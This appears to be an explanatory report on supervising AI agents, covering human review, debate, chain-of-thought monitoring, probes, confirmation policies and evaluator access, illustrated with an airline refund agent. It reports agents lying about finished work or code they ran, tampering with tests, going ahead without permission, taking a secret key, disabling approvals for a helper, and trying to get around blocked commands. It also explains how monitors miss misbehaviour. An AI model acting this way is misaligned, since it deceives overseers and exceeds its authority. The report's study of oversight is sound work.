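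Conditions at the company were unusually favourable for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. Results elsewhere are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the human review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% counting only continuously active projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review.

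### The price of a check

The company could have hired more reviewers, so its thinner review was partly an economic choice. The March 2026 Straits Times column *How can we tell good AI from bad?* discusses two working papers on this choice. "Some Simple Economics of AGI", by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, sorts tasks by how easy they are to automate and how easy they are to verify. Tasks that are easy to automate but hard to verify fall into the "runaway risk zone". One of the column's examples is a structural calculation for a building, which may look fine until the first storm.

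The airline's choice can be put into numbers. Let v be the cost of checking a refund, L the loss from a wrong one and h the cost of having a clerk process it from scratch, which she must do whenever she catches an error. Checking every refund pays for itself if

v < e × d × (L − h)

Suppose a check costs $2, a wrong refund $100 and processing a refund by hand $5, and the clerk catches 44% of errors. If the agent errs 5% of the time, a check saves $2.09 on average, slightly more than it costs. If the error rate falls to 1%, a check saves only 42 cents, and the airline saves money by dropping the checks. It then loses about $1 per refund to undetected errors, and it can't tell if a model update pushes the error rate back to 5%. Checking 300 random refunds a month would cost $600 and would probably reveal the jump.

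Checking an answer can also take as much work as producing it. Ashoo splits the verification of a medical answer into three steps. The physician has to confirm that the cited studies exist and contain what is attributed to them, that the model has interpreted them correctly, and that the conclusion follows and suits this patient. The first step is easy, but the last may require rebuilding the whole argument, and at that point Ashoo asks why anyone would use the AI at all.

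The second paper in the column, Joshua Gans's "A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence", compares using AI to crossing a river on planks, some of them weak. A traveller who can't tell which planks will break may sensibly prefer to row, even if most are sturdy. Knowing which planks are weak makes them much less dangerous, and the airline prefers agent A to agent B for the same reason. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement of how much this knowledge can help. Two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy, but to reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

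### Smaller decisions

A person who can't judge a whole piece of work might still be able to judge its parts. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied this idea to people who want a website but can't write a professional specification for one. Their system splits the specification into a tree of topics and asks the user simple questions about each, mostly to choose or rank options. The user can answer "don't know" or "don't care", and the system uses each answer to revise the remaining questions. The researchers tested the system against 37 detailed specifications based on real websites, counting how many of the requirements the finished document met.

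The paper's headline gain of 54% is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the share of requirements met rose from 0.359 after ordinary conversation to 0.554 with the tree. Ordinary conversation did worse than no conversation in that test. Google's own coding tool, which wrote the document straight from the opening request, scored 0.464, so the tree's gain over it was 19%. The gain over Anthropic's tool was under 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gain over OpenAI's was 39% for GPT-5.

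One language model played the users and another graded the documents. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did far better with a chatbot than real ones, which is a reason to discount the results from simulated users. Only one real person, a non-expert, tested the method, on 10 cases. The documents improved as that person answered more questions, but a single participant can't show how much others would gain. Zhou and colleagues say that the method is not meant for safety-critical work and that their study does not fully cover the supervision of code. The method helps a person state what they want before the model starts, but the person must still check afterwards whether they got it.

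*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers better evidence that splitting up a task can protect a person's judgement. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people who saw its two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Seeing the answers raised their accuracy only on questions the model had got right. People who answered sub-questions without seeing the model's answer did not show the same over-reliance. A refund clerk might similarly decide whether a letter counts as a medical reason before seeing the agent's decision.

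### Critics and debates

Other AI models can also flag possible mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again for six cases, with errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and a numeric rating that averaged the assessments of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

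The trial can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the general warning. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to catch, because those models were unlikely to make the same ones. An error that comes from a gap in the medical literature all four models learned from may still be rated green.

In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. The hope is that the judge can more easily spot a false argument when an equally capable opponent attacks it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

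*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which human judges made 507 judgements in all. Each judge chose between two statements about a little-known development in science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. The change after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%, was well within chance.

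Judges were right more often after the debate, but their final accuracy may be no better than chance. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. That would put the 95% range for the final accuracy at about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their test gives a p-value of 1.0 for that change, so it is not evidence of a real effect. A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

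An earlier experiment, on claims about COVID-19, found a similar advantage for debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy with a single adviser. Consultancy hurt judges who began with mainstream views the most, lowering their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. A stronger adviser can make this worse. In tests described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger language models acting as the adviser and became less accurate.

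Debate has failed under several conditions. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, short debates did not help judges answer reading-comprehension questions when the judges lacked full access to the text. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a source that the judge could not. Without that advantage, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and one 2026 study found that it helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Using a weaker model as the judge instead of a human was also unreliable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%.

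*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments on four oversight games in which every method, including debate, worked less well as the model grew stronger. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between overseer and model.

### Where supervision holds up

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, doubts that adding a person to an automated system achieves much by itself. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions, including that a system will hand over control when it can't handle a case, that explanations improve oversight, and that a person and a machine together outperform either alone. The CORA results fit the EDPS's doubts about the last two. On explanations, the EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less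 well when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

Other items on the list concern working conditions that laboratory experiments usually leave out. Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Its advisers had formal authority to overrule the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices, but their targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

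Supervision has worked elsewhere, however. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read slides with and without help from a specialised image model, not a chatbot. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error, so at most a tenth of the wrong predictions caused such harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, automation bias appeared in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but appeared to make the resulting errors more severe.

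These pathologists could look at the slide themselves, which is probably a large part of the explanation. The physicians in the chatbot trials often had only the written case and the model's account of it. A low error rate also helps, because users of a model that is wrong in 2.3% of readings have few chances to accept an error.

People also help when they look for different faults than AI agents do. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) studied three real experiments that a team of agents ran with one human supervisor. The supervisor spotted 18%, 8% and 18% of the errors that the team corrected. In two of the three experiments, the lead agent caught about as many of the other agents' errors as the supervisor did. Agents tended to find problems through code and logs, while the supervisor checked whether the results made physical sense. The percentages leave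 out errors that nobody caught, so they don't measure how many errors remained.

The supervisor rarely fixed the errors, and the agents did so instead. This works only if agents respond to objections. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found 42 cases in which a user tried to intervene or take over and failed. In 25 of them, the agent continued its mistake or made it worse after the user objected.

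## Whether a model can be monitored and its course corrected

A person can object to an agent's mistake only after noticing it. An airline whose agent settles a thousand refunds a day might have another program monitor the agent and alert a clerk when something looks wrong. The monitor, usually a language model too, reads the passenger's request, the agent's tool calls and reply, and, if the developer allows it, the agent's chain of thought.

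### What a chain of thought gives a monitor

Suppose a passenger with no right to a refund threatens to go to the newspapers, and the AI agent handling the claim records it as a medical case and pays. In the log, the payment looks like dozens of other medical refunds that day. But if the agent's chain of thought contains the words "the rules don't cover this, but calling it medical will get it through", a monitor that can read it has enough evidence to flag the refund.

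*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) is a paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations. Its main argument is that a model has to think in writing on hard tasks. Nearly all frontier language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A late layer can send its result back to an early one only by helping to write a token that the model then reads from the bottom of the stack. A long series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text. Because models learn to write from human text, people can by default understand what they write.

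Models also tend to think aloud when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit less dependable, since later training could remove it. Developers of reasoning models usually reward only the final answer, so training does not directly push a model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

The argument from necessity covers only tasks that require a lot of reasoning, and mislabelling one refund requires little. Korbak and colleagues think the most severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's systems unnoticed, probably require long planning, but they treat this as an open question. Even on a hard task, the written reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the network.

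This is why researchers distinguish two properties of a chain of thought. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if it reveals the information a monitor needs. OpenAI researchers give the example of a faithful chain of thought in French and a monitor that can't read French. A chain of thought can also be monitorable but unfaithful. The refund agent might guess an amount and then write out textbook arithmetic that it never used. If it also writes that it skipped the identity check, a monitor looking for skipped checks can still detect that.

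### How OpenAI measures monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by a team at OpenAI, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is cheating. Monitorability therefore depends on both the agent and the monitor. To measure it, the researchers need a source other than the chain of thought to tell them whether the actions have the property, and they built three types of evaluation that determine this in different ways.

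Intervention evaluations change one thing in the prompt and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. In the team's worked example, a model that is guessing picks option D on a four-way question 25% of the time. When the prompt adds that a professor recommends D, it picks D 85% of the time. The note must have caused at least the 60-point difference, so among the runs that ended in D, it was responsible for at least

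0.60 / 0.85 = 71%

A monitor gets full marks for catches if it reports the note's influence in at least 71% of the runs in which the model answers D, and proportionally less below that. This threshold is lenient. In the example, the model follows the professor 80% of the time and picks D by luck another 5%, so the note actually determines the answer in 94% of those runs. The gap shrinks when a model would rarely give the suggested answer unprompted, so the team recommends open-ended questions. Its more realistic tests include medical cases in which the patient suggests a diagnosis and accounts of personal quarrels in which the user has already taken a side.

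Process evaluations use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solution methods. In one problem, the model must calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three valid methods, all using the theory of relativity. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly used one of them, so the monitor should find evidence of at least one in the chain of thought. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model used none of them, because it may have chosen the right theorem and then made an arithmetic mistake. The evaluation can therefore measure how often the monitor detects a method the model used, but not how often it reports one the model didn't use.

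Outcome-property evaluations identify a behaviour from its results. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have tampered with them. In other tasks the tools are broken, and a judge checks whether the agent admits it could not do the job.

The researchers combine the monitor's two kinds of success into one score:

score = (share of bad cases it flags) × (share of good cases it leaves alone)

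The score is the share of misbehaving runs a monitor flags multiplied by the share of other runs it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags at random half the time scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The team rejected plain accuracy because models misbehave at different rates. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The product depends only on those two shares, so it allows a comparison between a model that often cheats and one that rarely does.

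The team used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and tested four OpenAI reasoning models (GPT-5 Thinking, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini) on the whole suite. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model only on the parts that need no tools. It excluded newer Claude and Gemini models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. o3-mini did best relative to the length of its chain of thought, followed by GPT-5 Thinking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI monitor may be better at reading OpenAI models' reasoning, so the comparison between developers is weak evidence.

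The comparison between reasoning settings is stronger. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which keeps roughly the same ability and makes monitoring easier but takes more computation. An airline that sets its refund agent to answer quickly saves money but leaves its monitor less reasoning to read.

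The information available to the monitor matters at least as much. Monitors with access only to the agent's tool calls and final answers performed moderately. Those with access only to the chain of thought performed much better, and those with access to everything generally performed best. Giving a weak monitor more time to think helped, particularly when it had access to the chain of thought. In preliminary tests, asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped.

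The main exception was the broken-tools tasks, where some agents falsely claimed to have finished the work and their reasoning showed no sign of the lie. The researchers point out that such a lie takes no planning, which fits the argument that only hard tasks force a model to think in writing. In the other outcome evaluations, the monitor misses they examined seemed to come from wrong labels.

The team also tested whether the suite could detect a decline by training one small model to be generally unclear in its reasoning and another to avoid three specific topics. The suite clearly detected the first model's decline, but the second model scored worse on only one of 13 evaluations. A developer with a narrower suite could easily have missed the second model's decline.

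### How many alerts are real

Because the score ignores how common bad behaviour is, it can't tell an airline how much work a monitor will create. Suppose the agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones raises

0.90 × 100 + 0.05 × 99,900 = 90 + 4,995 = 5,085 alerts

Only 90 of the roughly 5,090 alerts are real, or about one in 57, and another ten bad actions trigger no alert. Checking every alert takes about 424 hours at five minutes each. Experiments on human reviewers suggest that the people checking will also miss some of the 90.

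The rate of false alarms matters far more here than it does for the score:

| Good actions wrongly flagged | Alerts | Real alerts | Share that are real | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,085 | 90 | 1.8% | 0.855 |
| 1% | 1,089 | 90 | 8.3% | 0.891 |
| 0.1% | about 190 | 90 | 47% | 0.899 |

The workload falls by a factor of almost 27 from the top row to the bottom row, while the score barely changes. In practice, a stricter threshold would also let more bad actions through.

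One remedy is to pass every alert to a second monitor. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, 81 real alerts and about 250 false ones would remain, but the number of missed actions would rise from 10 to 19. Two monitors that fail on the same kinds of request will make the same mistakes, however, just as several versions of a program do when they vote. A monitor's usefulness also depends on what an alert triggers. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the response takes little effort, such as having the agent try the step again. Retrying would help with random errors, but an agent that always misreads vouchers would misread the voucher again.

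OpenAI's experience suggests that a monitor can work while raising very few alerts. According to the trade site SecurityBrief, the company monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months and received about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by its staff. At a 5% false-alarm rate, ten million sessions would have produced about 500,000 false alerts. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but it tests the monitor only on incidents that people noticed, and the number missed by both the monitor and employees is unknown.

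### A fragile opportunity

Korbak and colleagues call the ability to read a model's reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and describe several ways of losing it. The simplest is more of the current training. When developers reward only correct answers, nothing keeps the reasoning in plain English, and earlier experiments found that models trained this way could drift from it. Developers might also train the reasoning directly, to make it shorter or more polite, and it may then no longer reflect how the model reaches its decisions.

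Because the same network writes a model's reasoning and its reply, training the reply to please people may indirectly change the reasoning too. New architectures could also let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down.

There was some evidence against the first of these worries. *Monitoring Monitorability* followed two large OpenAI training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, although it fell noticeably in the middle of the second run. The team concluded that training at that scale had not materially reduced monitorability, but stressed that two runs were too few to settle the question. OpenAI now acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls for ways of auditing models that do not depend on the chain of thought.

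Astra's architecture has revived the last worry. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI built Astra with looped transformers, which run text through some of the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts told the magazine they were mainly concerned that other companies might follow OpenAI's example and take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of Korbak's co-authors, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

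Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might release an earlier version. But training a model's reasoning directly might make it reason more safely, and they thought a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in behaviour. They also declined to recommend that companies show chains of thought to users. Users could report problems, but companies would be tempted to train the reasoning to look good.

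### Why a good trace and a good monitor need separate evidence

When a monitor fails, the chain of thought may have become less informative, or the monitor may be bad at interpreting it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers often treat evidence of one property as progress towards the other, and present two case studies in which the evidence for the two properties diverged.

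In one study, open-weight models analysed code for security holes, and a jury of three OpenAI models judged whether each analysis was correct. The jury could see the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. It matched the human verdict on DeepSeek-14B's analyses only 42% of the time, when calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Across three models' analyses, it recognised only 4 of the 34 that were incorrect. For example, one model claimed that hidden null characters in a text would make a program reserve too little memory. The whole jury accepted this, although the flaw did not exist because every function involved stops at the same null character. A human expert with the same materials agreed with the original labels much better than the jury did (0.56 against about 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

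The researchers also have some evidence that the model's written reasoning was connected to its computation. When they altered the model's internal activity along a direction associated with finding a vulnerability, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This modest difference falls well short of proving the reasoning faithful. The case does show that a monitor can fail even when it has all the information it needs.

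The jury had to judge whether an expert argument was right, which is harder than noticing that an agent has written down its plan to cheat. The result therefore gives little reason to distrust monitoring for open misconduct. It matters more for a refund agent that misapplies a clause about connecting flights by honest mistake and explains its decision persuasively.

The other study found the opposite pattern. The researchers asked DeepSeek-14B factual questions and added that an expert endorsed a wrong option. In 48 cases, the model switched from a correct answer to the expert's choice. A monitor that read the reasoning and knew the correct answer sorted all 22 test cases correctly into changed and unchanged. By the formula for trials with no errors, this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 12.7%. More importantly, a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the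 test does not show that the reasoning helped. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the switch inside the model failed.

Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which links they have tested, and which they assume, in the chain from a model's computation to its reasoning, its answer and the monitor. In their example, a university could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in similar cases, but could not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the model reached its answer. Like OpenAI's team, they hold that a chain of thought can be useful without being faithful, and that the way to find out whether a monitor works is to test it.

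### Reading a model's activations

Another approach is to use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) and predicts something from them, such as whether the model is treating something it found as a security hole. Outside evaluators often can't use probes, because developers of closed models don't give them access to the activations.

In the security study, Li and colleagues trained probes to detect three steps of the model's reasoning. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5. But the researchers recorded the activations while the model reread its own text, and simple classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may have been detecting what the model was reading rather than its reasoning. The researchers also trained and tested the probes on different parts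 of the same 200 outputs, so the scores do not show whether the probes would work on another kind of task.

The evidence of transfer is weaker. The internal pattern that Heidari and colleagues linked to evaluation awareness carried over to real chats and benchmark questions, but differences in format may explain that. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, were tested more broadly on unfamiliar tasks. They averaged 0.796 across five of these tasks, while an ordinary model that only read the transcript averaged 0.828.

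### Training a model to report on itself

Asking an agent what it did is the simplest check, but models' answers are not reliable. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, claimed to have run code that it had never run, and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The paper suggests that ordinary training rewards models for being accurate about the world but rarely about themselves.

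Researchers added a second role to a language model, an observer that answers questions about the assistant in the third person. They trained it on questions with checkable answers. For some, it had to predict what the assistant would do with a request. For others, it had to read a reply and work out the hidden instruction behind it, such as to talk like a pirate. Because the observer and the assistant use the same network, the observer has access to whatever the assistant computed. The researchers also trained the assistant to keep answering as it had before.

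They then tested the observer on five tasks that its training had not covered: detecting flattery, lies told when a question came with a dangerous context, cheating on coding tasks, false claims (to have run code or to be human), and answers skewed by the model's own values. The average AUROC scores were as follows.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
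| Another, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant afterwards | 0.776 |

The training carried over to new tasks, mostly by improving the detection of flattery and skewed answers. On lies under pressure, the observer did slightly worse than the best alternative. Shared weights seem to matter, because two larger models that received the same training scored only 0.684 and 0.647. As a side effect of the training, asking the retrained assistant directly became almost as good as asking the observer, with a score of 0.892. The researchers aren't sure why.

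An AUROC of 0.907 is still too low for a practical alarm. If the scores of good and bad behaviour follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that AUROC would catch about 59% of bad behaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of good behaviour. That is a weaker monitor than the one that raised 5,085 alerts.

The study covers one medium-sized model, which answered without a chain of thought, so it can't show whether the observer would add anything to a monitor that reads the reasoning. The cheating test had only 40 cases. The researchers also didn't test the observer on a model with a deliberately hidden goal, where honest reports would be most valuable. They recommend against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to hide from it.

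### Asking first and staying within bounds

Noticing a problem helps only if someone can still change what the agent does, and correcting it is easier if the agent asks before taking a serious step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software, designed to lead agents into mistakes through ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when to pause for the user's approval, for example before a purchase.

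| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaving the organisation | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

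Adding a written policy to the older model reduced unauthorised transactions about as much as switching to the newer model without one. An airline could add such instructions in an afternoon. They helped Astra little overall, and its remaining failures were apparently of a kind that the policy did not prevent. These rates come from tests built to provoke mistakes, so they do not predict how often an agent would pay the wrong passenger on an ordinary day.

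Asking for permission also does little good if the agent does not wait for the answer. The card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to be open by accident. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after noting in its reasoning that they were automated. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, promises that the model "waits for your input on consequential decisions" but gives no figure for how often it does.

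In the same simulations, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise less often when its instructions set clear limits. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much that influenced its behaviour.

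OpenAI also tested what agents do after something blocks them. In Codex, a second model reviews risky commands and can refuse them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by attempting something similar, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the environment, Sol looked for another way through in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained directly on them. The 19% may overstate the problem, since OpenAI's researchers had found that models ignored warnings more often in such tests than in real coding work.

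To estimate behaviour in real use, OpenAI had each model replay the final turn of 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, with simulated tool responses. A monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. In one of the flagged turns, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

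Chance can hardly explain a difference of that size, but part of it might be misbehavior by Astra that the monitor missed. OpenAI classified these cases by judging the model's chain of thought, and Astra's is less informative. If the two models misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to catch Astra's misbehavior a little under half as often as Sol's to produce these counts. The tests of blocked commands do not have this weakness, because their evidence is the agent's actions. Their results also favor Astra, so it probably does stay within its limits better, though the size of the improvement in everyday work is less certain.

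### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

None of these tests involves a person telling a working agent to stop. A refused command comes closest, but there a program blocks a single step. The announcement of Astra describes a model that "changes course when asked", again with no figure. The 42 failed interventions in the previous section show that agents sometimes carry on despite an intervention, but the failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many interventions succeeded.

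A direct test of whether agents stop when ordered would not be hard to design. Testers could send an order to stop at random points in a few hundred tasks, then record how many agents obeyed and how many further actions each took. They would also need to include anything the agent had set in motion, since the order might not reach it. In one case OpenAI flagged, Astra set up a helper to check and merge code every hour, gave it far broader permissions than the job needed and turned off the approval of individual actions.

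Operators can also stop an agent without its cooperation. OpenAI's internal monitoring alerts staff, who can halt the work. For customers, automatic checks can pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex until the user has reviewed the action. For developers who reach the model through their own software, the checks can end the task. These checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and their value depends on speed. If a faulty refund agent makes a payment every two seconds and a clerk takes five minutes to respond to an alert, 150 payments go out in the meantime. SecurityBrief notes that OpenAI's monitor reviewed coding sessions after the fact, and that reducing the delay could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

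Whether people can undo an agent's work depends mostly on what the agent is connected to. If an agent issues 150 payments and they wait in a queue for an hour, a clerk can cancel them all. OpenAI's workplace tests count destructive actions but do not measure how many of them anyone could have reversed. The flagged cases would probably vary a lot in this respect. Engineers can usually roll back software that an agent released without review. If an agent uses a stolen key to read messages, they can replace the key, but the agent has already read the messages.

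To measure how many of its agent's wrong refunds it could reverse, an airline could plant 100 of them in a copy of its payment system and have clerks try to reverse them. The clerks might cancel 60 that are still in the queue and recover 15 from passengers who agree to pay the money back. The airline would lose the other 25 even if its monitor had caught every one, so the cap on what the agent may pay without approval should be low enough that the airline can bear those losses.

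## What evaluators and commentators say can be verified

An airline can plant wrong refunds in a copy of its own payment system, but it can't look inside the company that built the model. Much of what it believes about the model has to come from people who have seen more, such as the developer's staff, government institutes, independent evaluators and academics who study testing. Their judgement is also evidence, and its weight depends on what they have seen, what they stand to gain and exactly what they claim.

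Statements that go against the speaker's own interest deserve closer attention. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought, according to TechRadar's *We can’t control AI if we can’t control where it gets its information from*. He has seen evidence that outsiders have not, and the admission does not help OpenAI sell its models. Alex Mallen, who works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with people losing control of AI systems, might be expected to stress the danger, but he told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks to serve some long-term goal.

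Most doubts about verification fall into four groups, each of which calls for a different remedy. Some people doubt that test results carry over to other settings. Others think outsiders lack the access, money or independence to check developers' claims. Still others think developers and their models can shape the measures meant to assess them, and some expect current oversight methods to stop working.

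### Whether results carry over

Mallen told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply much beyond the settings of the test. Evaluators often call the difference between how a model performs in tests and how it behaves in use the evaluation gap. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. In her view, each step from a model to a complete system, and then to a group of agents, adds sources of variation to the result.

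More testing can reduce Reuel's problem, but it takes many runs. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, the average of 100 independent runs will typically be off by about four percentage points, and 400 runs cut that to two. If a more complicated system doubles the variance, the tester needs twice as many runs for the same precision. More testing of the same kind does not reduce Mallen's problem. Bean and colleagues could have asked their medical chatbots many more exam questions without learning how well people would do when using the chatbots. Real use can turn out better or worse than a test, so it makes more sense to widen the uncertainty around a test score than to subtract a fixed amount from it.

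Mallen's reassuring statement about long-term goals is hard to reconcile with his doubt, since it covers settings that nobody has tested. It probably rests on cases where models misbehaved and people could work out why. For example, the Hindustan Times editorial *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* reports that investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face found that OpenAI's agents had learned to fool the software that scored their tests, which is a short-term aim. Each investigated incident adds some support for Mallen's view, but these incidents would not include a model that successfully hid a long-term goal. A model without long-term goals can still make mistakes, such as refunding the wrong passenger.

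Conrad Stosz chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, and is head of governance at one of its members, Transluce. He told NPR that nobody can easily say whether evaluations are sufficient, because the answer depends on how powerful a model is, what people use it for and who has access to it. He still ranks evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about safety. As an evaluator he has an interest in that opinion, but his point about use is sound. The same test results might be enough to let an agent draft refunds but far too weak to let it pay them.

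In 2024, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was already worried that lawmakers and executives were counting on safety tests that did not yet exist, as TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported. Two and a half years later, *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) still called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. New evaluators may not fill the gap soon. Guidance written for them by NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, concentrates on automated evaluations, which the network expects them to run first. These largely measure what a model can do, but the airline also needs to know how consistently the model does it.

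### Access, money and independence

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before its release. It narrowed the scope of its work and then got only four days, NPR reports. According to AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A short deadline need not reduce the number of test cases much, because automated tests can run in parallel, but it probably leaves less time for the slower work of reading transcripts, following up strange results and repairing faulty tests.

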